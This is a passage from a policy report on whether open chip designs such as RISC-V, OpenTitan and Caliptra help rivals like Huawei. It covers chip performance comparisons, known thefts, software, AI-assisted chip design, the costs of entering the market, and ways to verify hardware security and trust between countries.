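Tenstorrent, a North American company led by the chip designer Jim Keller, sells much faster chips. Its Blackhole chip does about 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 6,000.

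| Chip | What is open | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVDLA, largest standard version | Circuit description | about 33 | Depends on the product |
| Tenstorrent Blackhole | Instruction set of its control cores, and most software | about 6,000 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia H100 | Little | 15,824 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | Little | 54,000 | 8 |

Tenstorrent's Blackhole chip has 38 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP) and 15 percent of its memory speed. It uses RISC-V mainly for control. Nassyr and colleagues describe its 16 larger RISC-V cores as helpers for Tenstorrent's own Tensix cores, which do the AI arithmetic. Tenstorrent publishes much of its software but keeps its chips' circuit designs private, so a rival copying Blackhole would still have to design most of it.

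In July 2026, the Chinese start-up EVAS Intelligence showed a RISC-V system for AI data centres that connects 32 to 128 of its Epoch chips (unrelated to the research institute Epoch AI). *刚刚，业界首个RISC-V AI算力超节点方案，首秀WAIC 2026* (云鹏, 2026), an admiring article about the launch, says the system matches current flagship products but gives no benchmark against Nvidia's. Investors recently valued EVAS at nearly 15 billion yuan (about $2 billion), so they evidently think it could become a serious competitor. The chip's instruction set is open, but EVAS says it developed the chip itself, and it did not release the circuit design at the launch.

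Most research on RISC-V and AI concerns much smaller devices. *RISC-V and Machine Learning* (Keshri, Singh and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and reports good progress on energy use in tasks such as speech recognition. It also reports that chips are hard to verify and that companies' private commands split the software into incompatible versions.

### What would Nvidia's designs add?

Supporters of secrecy worry most about a complete design for a leading AI chip becoming public. How much it would help Huawei depends on how good Huawei's own designs are, and they seem to be fairly good.

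Before the United States cut off Huawei's access, TSMC made AI chips for both Huawei and Nvidia on 7-nanometre processes. Huawei's Ascend 910A did 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 312 trillion for Nvidia's A100, according to *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on programming the Ascend. So with similar manufacturing, Huawei's chip reached 82 percent of the A100's speed. It was further behind on memory bandwidth, with 1.2 terabytes per second compared with the A100's 2.04.

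A rough calculation gives an upper limit on what the H100's design would add in arithmetic:

1. The H100 has a TPP of 19.4 per square millimetre.
2. TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, to which the H100's process belongs, fits about 1.5 times as many transistors into that area as its 7-nanometre process. On the older process, the same circuits would therefore have a TPP of about 12.8 per square millimetre.
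3. The dies in Huawei's 910C, from a 7-nanometre process, have about 9.4.
4. Dividing 12.8 by 9.4 gives 1.36, a gain of 36 percent.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because the circuits would also run more slowly on the older process. In the invented example, a 36 percent better design would bring total output to the equivalent of 204,000 chips, less than the 240,000 from doubling the memory. But the calculation covers only arithmetic, and Nvidia's ways of moving data around a chip and linking thousands of chips together might be worth more to Huawei.

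Huawei would also have to change Nvidia's design before SMIC could manufacture it. SMIC's best process fits about 18 percent fewer transistors into a square millimetre than TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, so an H100 made there would grow from 814 to nearly 1,000 square millimetres, more than a lithography machine can print in one piece. Engineers would have to shrink the design or split it in two and work out how to pass data between the halves. They would also have to redo the circuits that send signals off the chip and, as with any change of foundry, the layout.

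An older design would be easier for SMIC to manufacture but less useful. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 on a 7-nanometre process, which is closer to what SMIC can do. But each of the two dies in Huawei's 910C is smaller than an A100 and already has about 25 percent more total processing performance.

The tests would perhaps be the most useful files. Chip companies spend a large part of each project looking for mistakes before manufacturing, because an error in the finished chip can delay the project by months. Wang, Chen and colleagues say fast open processors are lacking partly because this checking is so difficult, and they publish their testing tools along with the XiangShan processor. A rival with Nvidia's tests would see which mistakes Nvidia had learned to look for.

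A published design also goes out of date. If Huawei needed two years to adapt the H100, Nvidia would be selling newer chips by the time the copy was ready, much as IBM was selling newer mainframes by the time the Soviet Union finished copying its older ones. Publishing one old design would help China far less than publishing every new one as it came out.

### What thieves have gained

Known thefts support the view that factories and experienced people matter more than design files. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data, including chip schematics. Nvidia confirmed losing some proprietary information. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while he was setting up a company in China. Nobody has publicly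 identified a competing chip that came out of either theft.

Cases in the memory industry have been more consequential. Engineers who left the American company Micron took trade secrets to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that was developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese manufacturer. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020, and a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. The United States had already put Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018, and American toolmakers had withdrawn their engineers from its plant. Jinhua had built the factory and worked on the technology for two years, but its plans for mass production stalled.

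Stolen knowledge can help a rival a great deal, if South Korean prosecutors are right about the memory maker CXMT. In December 2025 they charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory technology to the company. They allege that one engineer copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand and that the information helped CXMT make a much more advanced generation of memory. But the information covered manufacturing rather than circuit design, CXMT had the machines to use it, and it hired people from Samsung who could explain it.

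These cases probably understate the harm from theft, since a company that successfully used stolen designs would try to hide it. A well-run open project is more useful than stolen files of the same quality, because its users can ask the original engineers for help.

### Software

A chip's datasheet gives its top speed, but programs reach only part of that. In the model, performance per chip is therefore the top speed multiplied by the share that the software achieves. If better software raises that share from 40 to 48 percent, the country gains as much computing power as it would from a design with a 20 percent higher top speed, without needing new chips.

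Huawei's software already handles the most common AI calculation, multiplying large grids of numbers, well enough that there is little speed left to gain. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this multiplication reached 77 to 83 percent of an Ascend die's top speed with 8-bit numbers.

Training a whole model is harder, because the chips also have to exchange data and carry out many less common steps. Huawei reported in 2025 that about 6,000 of its Ascend chips ran at 30 percent of top speed while training a large model. Meta had reported 38 to 43 percent for its biggest Llama 3 model on H100s. Huawei's model was a mixture of experts, which is harder to train efficiently, so software may explain only part of the gap.

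Software also delays new chips. Rong Zhicheng, a co-founder of the Chinese RISC-V company 睿思芯科, told 证券日报 that adapting and tuning the software for an advanced processor can take more than a year. An open chip design would not save much of that time unless the software came with it.

Nvidia's design could help a rival because it would document the instruction set that Nvidia's chips use. The rival could build a chip that ran existing programs for Nvidia's chips without rewriting them. If its customers are reluctant to leave CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, that compatibility could be more useful than faster circuits. Nvidia's licence forbids some ways of running CUDA on other companies' hardware, but a Chinese company might ignore those terms within China.

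Chinese companies are publishing their own software. In July 2026, Alibaba's chip unit released the software for its Zhenwu AI chips (Wang, 2026, *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service*). The release lets customers fix problems themselves but gives rivals little they could use to copy the hardware.

### AI that designs chips

Keeping a design secret is less valuable if a rival's AI can produce one that is nearly as good. In 2023, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had an AI system design a simple RISC-V processor in under five hours. It was about as fast as an Intel 486, a chip from around 1990. By 2025 they had a successor, which they compared to an Arm core from 2012. Also in 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve system found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit, and Google's engineers checked the change and put it into an upcoming AI chip.

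AI is also speeding up the writing of chip software. EVAS says its AI agents have cut the time to write a kernel, a short program for one calculation, from weeks to days. The agents write a version, run it on a real or simulated chip, measure its speed and try again. The same method suits circuit design, because a simulator can test each attempt before anyone pays a foundry to make the chip.

This should narrow the gap between Nvidia's designs and China's, but probably not close it. Nvidia can use the same kind of AI, and it has more chips to run simulations on. Chinese models are also some months behind American ones. But that delay is short compared with the years it takes to develop a chip, so Chinese designers will have very capable AI help even if they never get the best models.

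AI would also make a published design more useful to a rival. Secrecy and foreign factories now provide much of their protection because it takes a lot of skilled work to understand somebody else's circuits and adapt them to a different process. If AI can do most of that work, a rival could turn a new open design into a layout for its own foundry in weeks instead of a year or more. Publishing would then give away more of the designer's lead, although the rival would still need working dies and memory to make the chip.

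## What do open designs give the countries that publish them?

Open instruction sets and designs make it cheaper to start a chip company, and they let outsiders look for flaws in security chips. They may also give a country more influence over standards and help rivals trust each other's hardware, but there is much less evidence for these two benefits. Almost none of the four requires publishing an AI chip's design.

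### Cheaper entry

A company that builds processors on Arm's technology usually pays a licence fee at the start and a royalty on every chip it sells. RISC-V has no such fees. There is no good estimate of its users' total savings, but Arm's accounts give a rough idea of the fees. In the year to March 2023, Arm earned about $1.7 billion in royalties on some 30 billion chips, or under 6 cents per chip on average, plus about $1 billion from licences and other sources.

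Six cents matters to a company that sells controllers for 50 cents, but very little to one designing an AI chip, because industry estimates put the cost of designing a complex 5-nanometre chip at several hundred million dollars. This fits how companies have used RISC-V so far, since most of the more than 2 billion RISC-V chips that CSIS counted in 2025 are small.

Small companies save more from free designs than from the free instruction set. Andrew Huang, an American who designs and sells electronics, opposed the proposed limits on RISC-V in a letter to the White House (Huang's *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, 2023). His products use VexRiscv, a free processor core developed by engineers in Europe. He wrote that free tools and designs keep his overhead low enough to compete, though he gave no figures.

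Universities benefit in a similar way. A project called Tiny Tapeout puts hundreds of small designs on one chip, so a student can get a circuit manufactured for a few hundred dollars. But someone still has to pay for manufacturing when the designs are free. Efabless, which arranged much of this manufacturing, ran out of money and closed in March 2025.

Competition from RISC-V may benefit companies that still use Arm. In 2019 Arm began letting customers experiment with many of its designs for an annual fee starting at $75,000, and the next year it waived the fee for small start-ups. RISC-V was probably one reason. RISC-V also gives large customers an alternative to Arm. In October 2024 Arm threatened to cancel the licence under which the American company Qualcomm designs its own cores. Arm later withdrew the threat, but in December 2025 Qualcomm announced that it was buying Ventana, which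 designs RISC-V cores for servers.

Rivals also save by using open designs. China's SpacemiT, for example, developed a server processor in about three years with the help of two open designs. A free design is worth more to a company that can manufacture it well, and an American start-up can have it made on TSMC's newest process, while most Chinese designers of AI chips can't. But that advantage comes from the export controls, and it disappears for the cheap chips on which RISC-V saves the most, because Chinese foundries make those in large quantities on older processes.

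### Influence over the standard

American companies that take part in RISC-V help decide which commands become standard. If a company's proposal is adopted, it can keep the circuits and software it has already developed, while its competitors have to adapt theirs. CSIS argues that if American companies left, they might have to support several versions of RISC-V that they could no longer influence.

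RISC-V risks splitting into incompatible dialects because anyone can add private commands. Alibaba has already created one by accident. It built some of its cores around a draft of the commands for working on long rows of numbers, but RISC-V International changed the draft before ratifying it in 2021. Programs that use the final commands don't run properly on the older cores, so programmers had to maintain separate code for them.

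Alibaba's later cores follow the final version, which suggests that companies have a strong reason to return to the standard because they want to use everyone else's software. In October 2024 RISC-V International also ratified RVA23, a fixed set of extensions that software writers can expect a large processor to support. This should keep ordinary programs compatible, but it does less for AI chips, whose makers compete partly through private commands. A spokesperson for Ventana told CSIS that the goal is to take all new commands through RISC-V International, but that companies can "quickly blaze ahead" by themselves first.

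Continued membership doesn't guarantee that American members will lead the work rather than Chinese ones, and nobody has measured how that influence affects sales or security.

### European and Indian chips

Open instruction sets also let allies design processors without a licence from Intel or Arm. Europe's biggest such project is Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe (DARE), which aims to develop chips for supercomputers. According to EuroHPC JU, the European Union body that oversees it, DARE has a budget of €240 million and 38 partners in 13 countries. The EU pays up to half, and the participating states match its contribution (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

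DARE plans three chips: a general-purpose processor, an accelerator for high-precision scientific calculations, and a chip for running AI models. Its budget was about $260 million when the project started, which is small for this work. Nvidia now takes in that much revenue in about five hours. The Next Platform notes that the money covers only the first phase and that later funding is unclear.

The project soon ran into trouble with Codasip, the Munich company leading work on its general-purpose processor. In July 2025 Codasip put itself up for sale. It advertised more than €119 million in grants and equity from European and national bodies, most of which it had yet to receive, and said a buyer could take over the funds on reasonable terms (Codasip, 2025). In April 2026 Codasip (2026) announced that it was selling its low-end RISC-V processor business to an American chip company and would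 concentrate on security. DARE (2026) said work was continuing as planned, but Valerio (2026) reported that the project was exploring alternatives to Codasip.

The open instruction set didn't keep European chip expertise under European control, but it made the loss easier to repair, because another company doesn't need Codasip's permission to design a processor that runs the same software. That company will have to redo the engineering unless Codasip shares its circuit designs.

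The AI chip has gone better. In November 2026 the Dutch company Axelera unveiled Titania, which had won it up to €61.6 million through DARE. According to Burke's *Axelera Titania Brings Native FP8 and FP4 to In-Memory Compute*, the chip uses RISC-V for control and should go into servers in 2027. Axelera has not published the circuits that do the AI arithmetic, so Titania shows what an open standard can do but offers little evidence about open designs.

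DARE would also leave Europe dependent on Taiwan. HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, reports that the partners plan to have TSMC make the chips on a 7-nanometre or newer process. India has used a domestic foundry instead. In early 2025, the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and India's space agency successfully started up a spacecraft controller based on Shakti, the institute's family of open RISC-V processors. A state-owned Indian foundry made the chip, but on a 180-nanometre process that dates from around 2000. Neither programme yet gives the United States a new source of advanced chips.

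The US government may not welcome all of this independence. It can pressure European companies that need American processor technology by threatening their licences, and RISC-V weakens that threat. European officials want to depend less on American suppliers as well as Asian ones.

### What inspectors found in OpenTitan

The best evidence that openness improves security comes from OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust. A root of trust is a small chip, or part of a larger one, that checks a computer's start-up software before letting it run and stores the secret keys that prove the computer's identity. If an attacker controls it, the computer's other defences are unreliable.

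Google and its partners, including the British non-profit lowRISC, made the OpenTitan project public in 2019. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that the first chips, made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton, were on sale inside Chromebook laptops. More than 275 people have contributed to the project, which runs over 40,000 tests every night. A buyer who distrusts Nuvoton can have another company make chips from the same design.

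Outsiders have found flaws in OpenTitan. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes how one group traced a weakness to the controller for the memory that holds permanent settings and keys, and wrote a fix that the project accepted. The flaw leaked some information about a key. Cambridge Network's *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust* explains that an attacker was unlikely to be able to exploit it, and that OpenTitan fixed it as a precaution.

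In *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects*, Ah-kiow and Tan (2024) manually classified 170 design bugs from OpenTitan's public records. They judged that 53 percent could affect security. Developers closed those reports in 21 days on average, compared with 36 days for other bugs. Almost any mistake in a security chip can matter for security, so the high share doesn't mean that OpenTitan is badly made. It also can't show that OpenTitan is safer than a closed chip, because the makers of closed chips rarely publish such records.

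AI has made inspection much cheaper. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read OpenTitan and two related open projects, propose flaws, challenge one another's proposals and write tests to reproduce the flaws that survived. Maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security bugs, though some are probably the same bug found in several runs. Eight were in OpenTitan, and a scan of the top level of its circuit description found five of those for about $146.

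A scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a design is safe. MacDonald and colleagues also tested the system on 34 known bugs in Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips. It found 10 of them with one AI model and 17 with a stronger one. Consultants had already spent 30 person-days reviewing Caliptra in 2023, and its developers had fixed every problem the consultants reported, according to NCC Group (2023).

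### Attackers can read it too

Anyone can run the same search for $146 and keep the results secret. *SYNFI* (2022), a paper on testing OpenTitan, acknowledges that an open design could help attackers find weaknesses. That risk is more serious for chips than for software, because nobody can patch a flaw in a chip's circuits or permanent start-up code after manufacture. MacDonald and colleagues withheld the details of their findings partly for this reason.

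Secrecy is an unreliable defence, though. Apple had never released the permanent start-up code of its iPhones, but in 2019 a researcher published a way to exploit it in several generations of the phone, and Apple could not repair those already sold. A closed design slows attackers, but it also shuts out most of the people who would report a flaw. Openness probably helps if many capable people check the design before manufacture, and it may do harm if nobody does.

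Publishing a design also doesn't remove weaknesses common to most processors. *Side-Channel Attacks on RISC-V Processors* (Ahmadi, Khalid and Shafique, 2021) describes an attack on encryption software that revealed parts of the secret key by measuring how long the processor took to fetch data. The attack worked on both an open RISC-V core and a commercial RISC-V chip.

Some flaws appear only in the finished chip. An attacker can measure its power use to work out a key, or fire a laser at a transistor to make it skip a security check. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC worked with Google and lowRISC to test real OpenTitan chips against such attacks. The work led to several improvements, according to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust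 (RoT)*. A laboratory can test a closed chip in the same way, but outsiders can more easily repeat the tests on an open one.

### Does the chip match the design?

Even a flawless published design doesn't prove that the chip in a buyer's computer is safe. Somebody could add a back door of a few transistors during layout or at the foundry.

Ordinary testing would probably miss hidden circuits. Suppose a hidden circuit does nothing until it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

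A more direct check is to strip the chip down layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. German researchers led by Endres Puschner tried this in 2023 on four chips and found 37 of the 40 places where the layouts differed from the chips. The three they missed were all in the newest chip, which was made on a 28-nanometre process. AI chips have much smaller features. The inspector also needs the layout, which usually stays private.

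Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate the chance of picking at least one tampered chip:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of chips that inspectors sample and n is the number of tampered chips. If inspectors sample one chip in a thousand and an attacker has altered 1,000, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 63 percent. With only 100 altered chips, it falls to about 10 percent. Sampling can therefore deter tampering with a whole data centre's worth of chips, but it gives little protection against a few altered chips meant for one important target.

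### Can open security parts help rivals trust each other?

Governments may want AI chips to provide proof of their location, as in the proposed checks against smuggling, or of what they are running. Aarne and Petrie discuss a more ambitious version called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would have a separate security processor, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The security processor could, for example, confirm that a data centre had followed agreed safety rules when training a model, or block work that broke them.

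Two countries could use such a system to verify an agreement only if both trusted it. The country checking the chips has to believe that the chips' owner can't fake the reports, and the owner has to believe that the security processor doesn't also spy on it or let a foreign government switch the chips off. Publishing the design mainly reassures the owner, whose engineers can read exactly what the processor does.

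China's complaint about the H20 shows how important that fear can be. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the chip in July 2025, claiming that American experts had said the company's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or "kill switches" and argued that building them in would be a gift to hackers. The state newspaper People's Daily replied that Nvidia had to provide convincing proof.

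The regulator published no evidence of a back door, but Nvidia had no good way to prove there wasn't one without revealing its circuits. Publishing just the parts that store keys and report location would have let Chinese engineers check those functions without learning how the chip does its arithmetic. They could still have suspected a shutdown circuit elsewhere in the processor. An open security processor would do more to ease that suspicion if all data entering and leaving the AI chip had to pass through it, since it could then block unexpected commands.

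Open designs can hide weaknesses too. Aarne and Petrie mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers in which many cryptographers believe the US National Security Agency planted a back door. The US government published the method in 2006. Two Microsoft researchers inspected it and pointed out the possible back door the following year, but some companies kept using the method in their products until 2013 or later.

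Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries that distrust each other could design the security processor together and justify each choice to one another. Alternatively, each side could build its own, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither side would then have to trust the other's processor. They think the duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 percent of the system's cost to 10 percent, which seems acceptable for an agreement between great powers. The enclosure is a harder problem, because engineers have no established method for proving that a physical barrier is secure.

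Aarne and Petrie name two existing projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible starting points for such a system. Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022. But no rival governments have agreed to rely on such a system, and publishing a design cannot persuade a government that is unwilling to trust it. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it might have discouraged purchases of the H20 whatever Nvidia published.

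### Which benefits need an open AI chip?

The table ranks the benefits by the strength of the evidence.

| Benefit | Evidence | What has to be open |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper entry | Strong for small chips: companies have shipped billions, though nobody has measured the savings well | Instruction set, and ideally some processor cores |
| Finding security flaws | Fairly strong: outsiders found flaws and developers fixed them, but there is no good comparison with closed chips | Security parts |
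| Influence and allied supply | Mixed: American companies help write the standard, but allied programmes are small or use old processes | Instruction set |
| Trust between rivals | Weak: detailed proposals and some components, but no working agreement | Security parts |

An open AI chip would offer additional benefits to two groups. Start-ups that want to build AI chips would save far more from a complete, modern design than from a free instruction set, but so would their Chinese competitors. Buyers who suspect a hidden shutdown circuit in the main processor would want to read that processor's design as well as the security part's, but would still have to check that the foundry had made the chip as published.
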